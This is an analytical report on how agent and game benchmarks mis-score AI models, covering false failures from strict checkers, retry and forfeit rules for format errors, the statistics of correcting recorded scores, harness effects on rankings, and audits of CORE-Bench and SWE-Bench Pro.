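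In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 public runs, all recorded as failures: 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 93 from the collection Lù and colleagues had assembled. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. They reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. When the two groups agreed on a label, it was final; otherwise, a majority vote decided it. For the remaining 46 runs, the audit used the label that the models shared. The models agreed on whether the agent had failed in 92.7% of all runs, so most of the 74 disagreements were about why it had failed.

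| Benchmark | Runs audited | Real failures | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The 16 false failures make up 10.7% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7% to 16.6%. Another 4.7% are broken tasks, and 3.3% are unclear. Adding the false failures and broken tasks gives 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3%.

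A WebArena agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five recommendations, but the benchmark recorded a failure. Dong and colleagues blame string matching for this and for WebArena's other four false failures. The problems in the broken tasks were unrelated to how the agent wrote its answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next, and an OSWorld agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

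The eight OSWorld cases were valid solutions that the checkers were not written to accept. They occurred even though the runs used OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, says it addressed more than 300 issues in that revision, including problems with evaluation. The WebArena runs used the original checkers, so the audit does not test WebArena Verified.

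A false-failure rate of 10.7% is compatible with checkers that reject 44% of successes because the two figures have different denominators. The first is a share of recorded failures, most of which are real, and the second is a share of successful runs. If agents actually succeeded in a fifth of all runs, and checkers were as accurate as Lù and colleagues measured, about 10% of recorded failures would be false.

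The rates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain. The audit's interval method gives a range of about 10% to 42% for WebArena's 5 false failures in 23 runs, and WorkArena's zero in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The measured error rate also depended on the annotator. Among the 104 runs that all four annotators reviewed, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each found 13.5%, and the other human group found 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10.

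The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it doesn't measure false passes. It also groups answers in an unexpected format with valid solutions reached by another route. The eight OSWorld cases were valid solutions of this kind. Without them, at most eight cases, or 5.3% of the sample, could involve the form of an answer. String matching rejected five of these, or 3.3% of the sample.

Some of the 122 failures counted as real could also be harness errors. Dong and colleagues attribute nine of them to agents choosing the wrong position or control, and six to invalid tool arguments. If a harness failed to convert a model's click coordinates, the screenshots would show a click in the wrong place, and an annotator could easily blame the agent.

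## Retries, forfeits and penalties for format errors

A checker grades a finished task once, but a game harness can reject a move while play continues. The harness then needs rules for how many times the model may retry and what happens if it keeps failing. Depending on those rules, an unreadable answer can have almost no effect or lose the model the game.

### What a rejected move costs

Game Arena has a different rule for each of its three games.

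| Game | Attempts per turn | If the last attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 | The model loses the game |
| Poker | 2 | The harness checks if there is no bet to answer, and otherwise folds |
| Werewolf | Up to a set limit | The model forfeits its turn |

The chess penalty applies regardless of the position. In the endgame where Black can checkmate with "Rh5", four rejected answers would turn a win into a loss.

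In poker, how much a player loses from a forced fold depends on the hand. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a hand in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 calls a bet of 4 chips with a pair of queens and wins 20 chips from GPT-5 mini. If the harness had rejected that call twice, it would have folded Claude's hand, and Claude would have lost the 6 chips it had already put in. The difference is 26 chips, or 13 big blinds (a big blind is a compulsory bet, here 2 chips). Claude's average profit in the tournament was 12.8 big blinds per 100 hands, so one such fold in every 100 hands would have wiped it out.

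A forced fold can also help the model. Later in the same hand, GPT-5 mini paid 10 chips to call with a losing pair of tens. If the harness had rejected two attempts to call, the forced fold would have saved it those chips. A default check or fold replaces the model's move, but at least the harness chooses it by a fixed rule instead of searching the model's reasoning for one.

Werewolf is a game of hidden roles in which players discuss who the werewolves are and vote to exile suspects. A player who loses a turn may lose only a message, but can also lose a decisive vote. If seven players remain and vote 4 to 3 to exile someone, one lost vote from the majority makes it a tie, and under Game Arena's rules nobody leaves. This hurts the whole team, including models that answered correctly. To make lost turns less likely, the harness uses a lenient JSON parser and, if the prompt has grown too long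 for the model, retries with only the most recent 75% of the history.

Some other benchmarks penalize format errors less severely. *ChessArena* allows five retries before a forfeit, compared with three for chess in Game Arena. Each of Epoch AI's 100 puzzles requires only one move, so a model loses credit for at most one puzzle when its answer is unreadable. Epoch AI counts that puzzle as unanswered instead of incorrect.

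### Random slips and persistent mismatches

Retries work well against random slips, such as a forgotten quotation mark. Suppose 5% of a model's responses fail, each independently of the others. The chance that four attempts in a row fail is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Over a game of 40 turns, the chance of a forfeit is 1 − (1 − 0.05⁴)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 4,000.

Retries help much less when the model and the harness use different notation. Suppose a harness accepts castling only as "O-O", with capital letters, and a model always writes "0-0", with zeros. If the model sends the same text again, the harness will reject it again, however many retries it allows. If 1% of turns trigger a mismatch like this, the chance of a forfeit in 40 turns is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

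| Attempts per turn | Games forfeited when 5% of attempts fail at random | Games forfeited when 1% of turns trigger a persistent mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 33% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.025% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.00006% | 33% |

The 33% figure holds only if the model never changes its answer. A model that has just read that castling is illegal may well choose something else. The game then continues and the harness records a successful retry, but the model has given up the move it preferred. A mismatch can therefore weaken a model's play without causing a forfeit.

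A mismatch may also be hard to spot in the retry totals. A model that forfeits a third of its games through a mismatch uses three retries in each forfeited game, or about one per game across all its games. A model whose attempts fail at random 20% of the time would average about ten retries per game but forfeit only 6% of its games.

*ChessArena* publishes enough data to check roughly whether failures occur at random. If they do, a model's expected number of forfeits is the share of its attempts that failed, raised to the sixth power (for six attempts) and multiplied by the number of turns it played. The table covers four models that played without a list of legal moves.

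| Model | Unreadable responses | Illegal moves | Forfeits expected if attempts were independent | Actual forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51.1% | 1.6% | 11 | 6 in 28 games |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 9.2% | 6 | 11 in 28 games |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 18.4% | 1 | 34 in 106 games |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 40.8% | 2 | 14 in 48 games |

Almost all of o3's failures were unreadable responses, and it forfeited fewer games than it would have if its failures were independent. It seems to have recovered well, which fits *ChessArena*'s observation that reasoning models often correct their format on a later attempt. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 failed mostly through illegal moves and forfeited far more games than independent failures would have caused, so their failures must have tended to occur in a row. A position that confuses a model once will probably confuse it again. The benchmark also uses a low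 temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's output less random, so a model is likely to repeat its answer.

A notation mismatch would also produce runs of failures. This explanation is less likely here because the harness accepts both UCI and SAN, but these totals can't rule it out.

The same arithmetic applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Illegal moves caused 78% of its losses in Kaggle's chess competition, according to *AutoHarness*. If Flash lost half its games and the games lasted 40 turns, it forfeited 39% of them. Independent errors could explain that rate only if a third of its attempts failed. It is more plausible that Flash made fewer errors but repeated them when it retried.

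### What a retry message should say

The retry message largely determines whether a model can get out of such a run. For example, in the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models play by sending text commands. The three commands show the board, list the legal moves or make a move, as in "make_move e2e4". If the harness can't find a command in the response, it replies that the action is invalid and lists the three commands with their exact syntax. If the move is illegal, the harness repeats the move as it read it and adds the current position.

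In the sample message for an illegal move, a model playing Black has tried to move from b6 to c5. The message also shows the position, which has a white knight on b6, so the piece belonged to the model's opponent. The model can see its mistake, as can anyone who later checks the record to see whether the harness was at fault.

Game Arena's chess harness tells the model that a rejected move was illegal, whatever the cause. If the real problem was the format, this message is false and leads the model to look for a chess error that isn't there. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues withhold details because they want the model to recover through its own reasoning. That makes sense for illegal moves, since knowing the rules is part of playing chess. But a message that the harness found no move after "Final Answer:" would reveal nothing about the position.

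When a harness can't parse a response, it should report that it found no action, show the required format with an example, and invite the model to send the same move again. It should not comment on the move, because it hasn't parsed it.

The error message for an illegal move should show both the model's text and how the harness interpreted it. Repeating the text alone can expose a parser that extracted the wrong move, but not a wrong coordinate convention. In the noughts-and-crosses game with reversed rows, a message such as "c1 was read as the bottom-right square, which is occupied" would reveal the problem immediately.

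The harness could also list the legal moves, which would fix many notation mismatches because the model could copy the exact string. It would also help models that don't know the rules. In *ChessArena*'s Blitz mode, GPT-4.1's illegal-move rate fell from 18.4% to 1.6% when it received the list, and its forfeits fell from 34 in 106 games to 12 in 182.

But the list may make models play worse. On 1,008 chess puzzles, GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% without the list and 7.2% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 19.9% to 14.0%, and o3 from 58.6% to 55.6%. A reasonable compromise would be to show the list only after a failed attempt, so that the model makes its first choice without it.

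The harness code that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for *AutoHarness* checks whether each move is legal before it reaches the game. If a move fails this check, the code prompts Flash again with a warning. With the check, Flash outperformed plain Flash in 12 of 16 two-player games, with an overall win rate of 64.8%. Both versions used the same prompt, so the result is good evidence that rejected moves had made plain Flash's results understate its playing ability. It does not show how many of those moves were sound but badly written.

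### Game Arena's retry counts

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give approximate retry counts for some of the models in their chess tournament.

| Model | Average retries per game |
|---|---|
| Best-performing Gemini model | Fewer than 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Usually well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | More than 5, often more than 10 |

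The text gives these figures per game, but a figure caption labels the averages as per turn. The text must be right, because a model gets at most three retries per turn and so could not average more than five.

The counts also depend on the opponent's strength. One common failure was leaving the king in check, which is a real chess error. This and the rise in retries later in the game suggest that the weaker models mostly made illegal moves.

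The counts are less informative about the models in the middle of the table. They combine illegal moves with malformed ones, and a mismatch on 1% of turns would add only about one retry per game, so a model with that problem could have the same average as o3 or Grok 4. To rule it out, someone would have to separate the retries by cause and check whether the model had sent the same move several times in a row.

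Format errors can outnumber illegal moves. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 123 responses with no recognisable command and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, so format errors made up 62% of these mistakes. Game Arena tested newer models with a simpler answer format, so its share of format errors is probably lower, but its totals don't show how much lower.

### Should format errors count against the model?

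Kolasani and colleagues deliberately count format errors against models. Their benchmark is meant to measure both instruction-following and reasoning, because an agent has to send valid commands before it can do anything useful. Each model first plays 30 games against an opponent that moves at random, which tests whether it can finish a game. A model loses if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action or uses ten exchanges without making a move. Among the 44 models that scored above zero, these failures ended 71.9% of games for models without special training in reasoning and 24.4% for reasoning models. Another 35 models lost every game this way.

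*ChessArena* also treats poor formatting as a weakness of the model, along with weak tactics and trouble keeping track of long games. But it presents itself as a test of strategic reasoning, and its rating counts a loss by forfeit the same as a loss by checkmate.

The argument against penalizing format errors is that a score labelled as playing strength should measure only play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the same principle to explain their poker prompts, which follow a familiar format so that formatting doesn't distort the measurement of strategy. But their chess ratings include games that a model lost after four unreadable answers.

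Forfeits can easily outweigh the quality of play in a model's score. In the games against the random opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, DeepSeek-R1 won 7 games by checkmate, drew 5 and lost 18 through invalid actions or too many exchanges, for a score of 31.7%. Qwen2.5-Max won no games, drew 29 and lost one, for a score of 48.3%. Its higher score came from completing more games and is not good evidence that it was better at chess.

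The random player in *ChessArena* has a higher rating than several language models. It won 91 games, 87 of them because its opponent forfeited, and lost 67 by checkmate. It picks from a list of legal moves, so it can easily avoid illegal ones. The lower-rated models were worse at submitting legal moves, but their ratings don't show that the legal moves they did submit were worse than random. Across all 1,218 games in the benchmark, forfeits (31.1%) were more common than checkmates (25.2%).

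Kolasani and colleagues also tried separating choosing a move from writing the command. They combined DeepSeek-R1's suggestions with two from GPT-4.1 Mini and had another model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final response. The score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%, and every game ended naturally. A similar combination built around Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.9%, while Gemini alone scored 41.9% in one set of results and 53.0% in another.

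They attribute the gains to better instruction-following. That is probably right, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 43.8% and 30.4% on their own. But the helpers also suggested moves, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of format. A cleaner test would have the second model rewrite R1's answer without seeing the board or suggesting moves.

### Stated, ambiguous and unstated formats

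Whether a penalty is fair depends partly on the instructions the model received. The LLM Chess prompt lists the three commands and gives an example move, and the retry message repeats the syntax. A model that still fails three times has failed to follow clear instructions, and an instruction-following benchmark should count that. The objection about playing strength still applies, because the mistake is in formatting rather than chess.

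When instructions are ambiguous, a format error is weak evidence even about a model's ability to follow instructions. *ChessArena*'s Bullet mode forbids written reasoning, and its prompt tells the model to output only its move, with no other words. The prompt also says that the move must follow the format shown earlier, which in the other modes means putting it inside `<answer>` tags. A model could reasonably leave out the tags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unreadable responses rose from 0.3% in Blitz mode to 25.3% in Bullet mode, though three other models had none in Bullet mode. The benchmark does not report what Claude wrote, and the conflicting instructions are only one possible cause.

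Retries kept Claude from forfeiting any of its 34 Bullet games. A benchmark that scored only the first response would have counted a quarter of Claude's answers as failures.

A model isn't at fault for breaking a format rule it was never told. If the prompt numbers the rows 1 to 9 without saying which end is row 1, as in Kaggle's sample explanation, one of the two reasonable readings is wrong. Penalising that reading measures only whether the model guessed the intended convention. The harness can correct this by explaining the rule in its first retry message. It is then fairer to count a further failure.

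Limits on the number of exchanges raise the same problem. The LLM Chess prompt omits the rule that a model loses after ten exchanges without a move. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 26.2% of its 84 games this way and only 3.6% through invalid actions. Kolasani and colleagues say that models that lose this way usually keep asking for the board and the legal moves. Ten exchanges should be plenty, so the repetition is a real weakness, but a warning after the eighth would show whether the model was stuck or didn't know about the limit.

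Some failures have nothing to do with the model's answer. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes returned no response within ten minutes, and Kolasani and colleagues suspect the cause was OpenAI's servers or how they handled long reasoning. They excluded timed-out games against the random opponent but say they counted them as losses against a chess engine. The published results don't seem to match this. At the engine's lowest level, six of the 33 games played by o4-mini on its high reasoning setting timed out, but its score of 61.1% is based on the other 27. Counting the six as losses would lower it to 50%.

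### Reporting play and compliance separately

Benchmarks could satisfy both sides of the dispute by publishing the results of completed games alongside separate forfeit rates for unreadable responses and illegal moves. They could still report an overall score that combines all of these results, as long as they labeled it clearly. Someone choosing a model to run unattended would care about that score, while someone studying chess ability would look at the completed games.

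Leaving out forfeited games also biases the results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79% in the 12 games it completed against the random opponent, but the other 18 may have contained harder positions or worse play. In Game Arena, retries become more common as positions grow more complex, so dropping the forfeits would probably inflate the weaker models' scores.

It also does not remove every effect of the format. In the main LLM Chess results, o4-mini on its low reasoning setting lost none of its 74 games against the random opponent through invalid actions or too many exchanges. Yet when Kolasani and colleagues put the board and legal moves in the prompt, so that the model needed only one command, its score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Each figure comes from only 30 games, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model seems to have played worse when it had to request the information itself, even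 though it made the requests correctly.

A benchmark could also report which side was winning when a chess game ended in a forfeit. Game Arena already uses the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's chances throughout a game. A model that forfeits from a winning position has probably lost points for something other than its chess, so reviewers should check those games first for moves the harness misread.

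## From wrong verdicts to wrong scores and rankings

A wrongly rejected answer or forfeited game is one wrong verdict, but people compare models by scores that average hundreds of verdicts. How much false failures lower a score depends on how often they happen and how often the model succeeds. Whether they change a ranking depends mostly on whether they affect some models more than others.

### The recorded score and the true score

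Suppose a model actually succeeds in a share s of its runs. Let f be the false-failure rate, the share of those successes that the benchmark records as failures. Let g be the false-success rate, the share of real failures that it records as successes.

Recorded successes then come from two sources. Real successes that the benchmark accepts make up s(1 − f) of all runs, and real failures that it lets through make up (1 − s)g. The recorded success rate p is their sum:

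p = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

Collecting the terms in s gives p = g + s(1 − f − g), so the true rate is:

s = (p − g) / (1 − f − g)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models that grade answers, but the algebra is the same for a parser or a checker.

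The web checkers that Lù and colleagues tested rejected 44% of successful runs, and 84% of the runs they passed had succeeded. If agents succeeded in 20% of runs, the checkers would pass about 2.7% of failed runs (g), and the recorded score would be about 13%.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If s is 50% and both f and g are 10%, the recorded score is exactly 50%, although one verdict in ten is wrong. Stronger models have more successes and fewer failures to misgrade, so false failures affect their scores more and false successes affect them less.

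The correction requires estimating f and g by checking a sample of runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator, 1 − f − g, is small. An error of one point in p becomes an error of 1.2 points in s when f is 15% and g is zero, but five points when f is 50% and g is 30%.

### How a weaker model comes out ahead

In a hypothetical comparison of two models, g is zero for both. Model A truly succeeds in 80% of runs, but the harness often misreads its format, so its f is 15%. Model B truly succeeds in 72% of runs, and its f is 2%.

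| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 72% |
| False-failure rate | 15% | 2% |
| Recorded score | 68% | 70.6% |
| Score corrected with each model's own rate | 80% | 72% |
| Score corrected with the average rate, 8.5% | 74.3% | 77.1% |

B ranks first, although A's true success rate is eight points higher. If the harness wrongly fails 2% of B's correct runs, B overtakes A once the harness wrongly fails more than 11.8% of A's correct runs.

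This can't happen if f and g are the same for both models and add up to less than 1. The recorded score then rises steadily with the true score, and errors only shrink the gap between the models. If both models had an f of 15%, their recorded scores would be 68% and 61.2%.

Correcting both scores with an average error rate leaves the wrong model on top, as the last row shows. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes that the grader errs equally often on all of them. That assumption is doubtful for format errors, because unreadable answers lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 29 points in the mathematics test described earlier, but lowered the 8B version's by less than one.

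Error rates can also differ between models for reasons unrelated to notation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark that instructed agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored it did better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the `stop` option from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several agent harnesses. A harness that still sent the option would have failed with those two models but worked normally with others.

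### Why the problem grows as models improve

When g is zero, false failures make up the fraction sf / (1 − s + sf) of all recorded failures. The table uses f = 5%.

| True success rate | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83.2% |

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct runs. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a thousand runs contain 500 real failures and 25 false ones. At 95%, they contain 50 real failures and about 48 false ones. The grader's error rate is the same, but false failures rise from about 5% of recorded failures to about half because the model has fewer real ones.

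Progress also becomes harder to see. A model that improves from 95% to 99% has eliminated four-fifths of its real failures, but its recorded failures fall by only about two-fifths.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, may have reached this stage. Epoch AI estimates on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that the benchmark has an error rate of 5 to 10%. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 458 of the 492 tasks they ran in a first attempt with the Claude Code harness. Its 7% failure rate is within Epoch AI's range, so flawed tasks could explain much of it. They may not explain all of it, because a model can sometimes pass a flawed task.

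The false-failure rate may rise with ability, since stronger agents find solutions that the task's author didn't foresee. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

### Why more trials don't help

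Running a benchmark more often reduces random error, but the average approaches p instead of s. After 50 independent runs, model A's recorded score of 68% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%, which just includes its true rate of 80%. After 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 65% to 71%, which excludes the true rate.

The same is true of the ranking. B would outscore A about 57% of the time with 50 runs each, 89% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

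Checking verdicts is a better use of the effort, although it adds its own uncertainty. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of A's real successes and find that the benchmark rejected 15. The true value of f could plausibly lie between 9% and 23%. Even if p were known exactly, the corrected score would then range from about 75% to 89%, which is a wide interval but contains the right answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides a confidence interval for the corrected score and a way to choose which cases to check to shorten that interval.

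### A rejected move changes the rest of the game

The formula treats a run as sound up to the point where the benchmark grades it. That works for a question with a written answer, where correcting the verdict corrects the result. But in a game, a harness that rejects or misplaces a move changes the position, and the model then chooses every later move in a different game from the one it would have played.

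If a harness misreads 0.5% of moves, about 18% of games in which the model makes 40 moves will contain at least one misread. Some misreads will make no difference, because the replacement move was just as good or the game was already decided, but others will turn a win into a loss, as in the noughts-and-crosses example. For whole games, f depends on when the misreads occur, so the error rate per move isn't enough to determine it.

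Correcting a misread move in the game record doesn't show who would have won. Someone would have to restart the game from that position, and both players might then choose differently.

When a harness misreads one player's moves, the opponent benefits. Suppose two equally strong models, A and B, never draw, so each should win half of their games against each other. If misread moves turn 10% of A's wins into losses, A's recorded win rate falls to 45% and B's rises to 55%. The gap between them is ten percentage points, twice what A lost. B would also look stronger than an equally good model that had never played A.

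### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers can look for harness effects by keeping the model fixed and changing the code around it. The results are hard to interpret because a new harness may both lower f by misreading fewer answers and raise s by giving the model better tools, instructions or memory. Only a drop in f means that the old harness was rejecting correct work.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. These gaps are much larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as a meaningful advance, but they don't show how much of the difference was misgrading, because Claude Code may have helped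 Opus fix more bugs.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of how a harness reads answers. It moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness and kept each benchmark's own success criteria. On AgentBench's database tasks, where it also kept the original tools, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose by 26.6 points. The run logs suggest that most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures. The original harness required actions in a text format, while the new one used structured tool calls, in which the model fills in named fields.

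| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench Database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench Database | Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

On the τ-bench Retail tasks, the ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5-Turbo were the better agent, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or caused formatting mismatches. The shared harness may therefore have fixed a format problem for one model and created one for another. Parsing failures were also DeepSeek-V3.2's largest failure category in the shared harness, at 37.8%. False-failure rates can therefore differ between models even when they all use the same harness.

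The study compares its results with scores published for the original harnesses, but on several benchmarks the prompts and orchestration changed along with the answer format. The database result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is good evidence of a parsing effect, but the drops on the customer-service tasks are much harder to explain.

Zhang and colleagues' valid completion rate helps to separate these causes. It is the share of runs that end normally and produce something the checker can evaluate, whether or not the answer is right. If one harness had a valid completion rate of 70% and the model solved 80% of the tasks it validly completed, 56% of all runs would be valid and successful. With rates of 95% and 60%, a second harness would reach almost the same result, 57%, but it would lose only 5% of runs before the checker could evaluate them, compared with 30% for the first. Across 52,168 runs, they found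 that the harness with the best task scores was not always the one with the most valid completions. The measure would still miss a misread click or a substituted move, because the run can end normally after either.

### How much of the difference is noise

A model's score also changes between runs with the same settings. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated runs with the same settings as a control. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and no harness was consistently best. Switching models changed 26%.

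One of Liu and Han's comparisons shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a harness effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. When Liu and Han repeated the run, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

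They did find real effects in particular pairings. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The likely cause was a limit on the length of each response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. As a result, 34 of OpenCode's runs ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. With a higher limit, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of the other harnesses by 14 points on the hard tasks.

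Other comparisons also find modest average effects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But the statistical model gives each harness one fixed effect, so it can't detect a harness that helps one model and hurts another. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in all three harness settings, and the best of three attempts differed by at most 0.035. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that choosing a harness for each model beat using one harness for all ten. The advantage held on unseen tasks in all 20 repetitions.

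The small average effects are reassuring about mature coding harnesses, but they are weak evidence about a new harness for a board game or a benchmark with its own answer format. An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, and Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Their own comparison also can't detect errors in the benchmark's tests, because all three harnesses are graded with the same tests. If a test rejects a correct repair every time, repeating the run or changing the harness won't reveal the error.

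### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

Corrected grading and a different harness both raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce particular results from a scientific paper using its code and data. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and reached 95% after bug fixes and a move to a less constrained harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's own team, separates the two effects.

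| Step | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent harness, original grading | 42% | |
| Claude Code harness, original grading | 78% | +36 points |
| Claude Code harness, corrected grading | 95% | +17 points |

About two-thirds of the 53-point gain came from the new harness and one-third from the grading, so misgrading does not account for all of it.

To make grading lenient, the team ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from the spread of the three results. When all three runs gave the same number, the spread was zero, so the interval had no width and the checker rejected answers that differed even slightly. In Anthropic's example, the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid interpretations.

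Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the problems. The CORE-Bench team checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. It also removed a task that had become impossible because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

The published figures are inconsistent by one task. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 77.78% for Opus 4.5, which fits 35 successes in 45 tasks. Adding eight successes and removing the impossible task would give 43 out of 44, or 98%. The team reports 95% with two remaining failures, which fits 42 out of 44. One of the eight tasks may already have been counted as a success.

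On that reading, seven of the ten recorded failures were false, two were real, and one task was impossible. The benchmark therefore failed the agent on 7 of the 42 tasks it solved correctly, or about 17%. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, or 9 of 45 tasks. At the same false-failure rate, only about 2 of their 36 recorded failures would have been false. The team says many of these errors became apparent only with capable agents.

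Changing the harness also reordered the models, even before anyone corrected the grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 went from first to last. The team isn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained 36 points, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. Either would change what the agent could do, so the gain is poor evidence of misgrading.

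The corrected 95% also shouldn't be compared with the other scores in the table, because the team describes checking only Opus 4.5's answers by hand, and the other models may have lost points on the same tasks. Regrading only one model can distort a ranking as much as the original error did.

### SWE-Bench Pro and safety decisions

OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides which safeguards a model needs. In February 2026, the company dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

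OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. After investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, 200 were labelled as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Some of these tasks had tests that required the exact class names the original programmers had used.

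Some of the flaws lower scores and others raise them. Overly strict tests reject working code over details that the prompt never specified, and underspecified prompts leave out requirements that hidden tests enforce. Both cause false failures, and prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour can too. Tests with low coverage check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete repairs pass. Low coverage was the flaw that the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks, but the figure was 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

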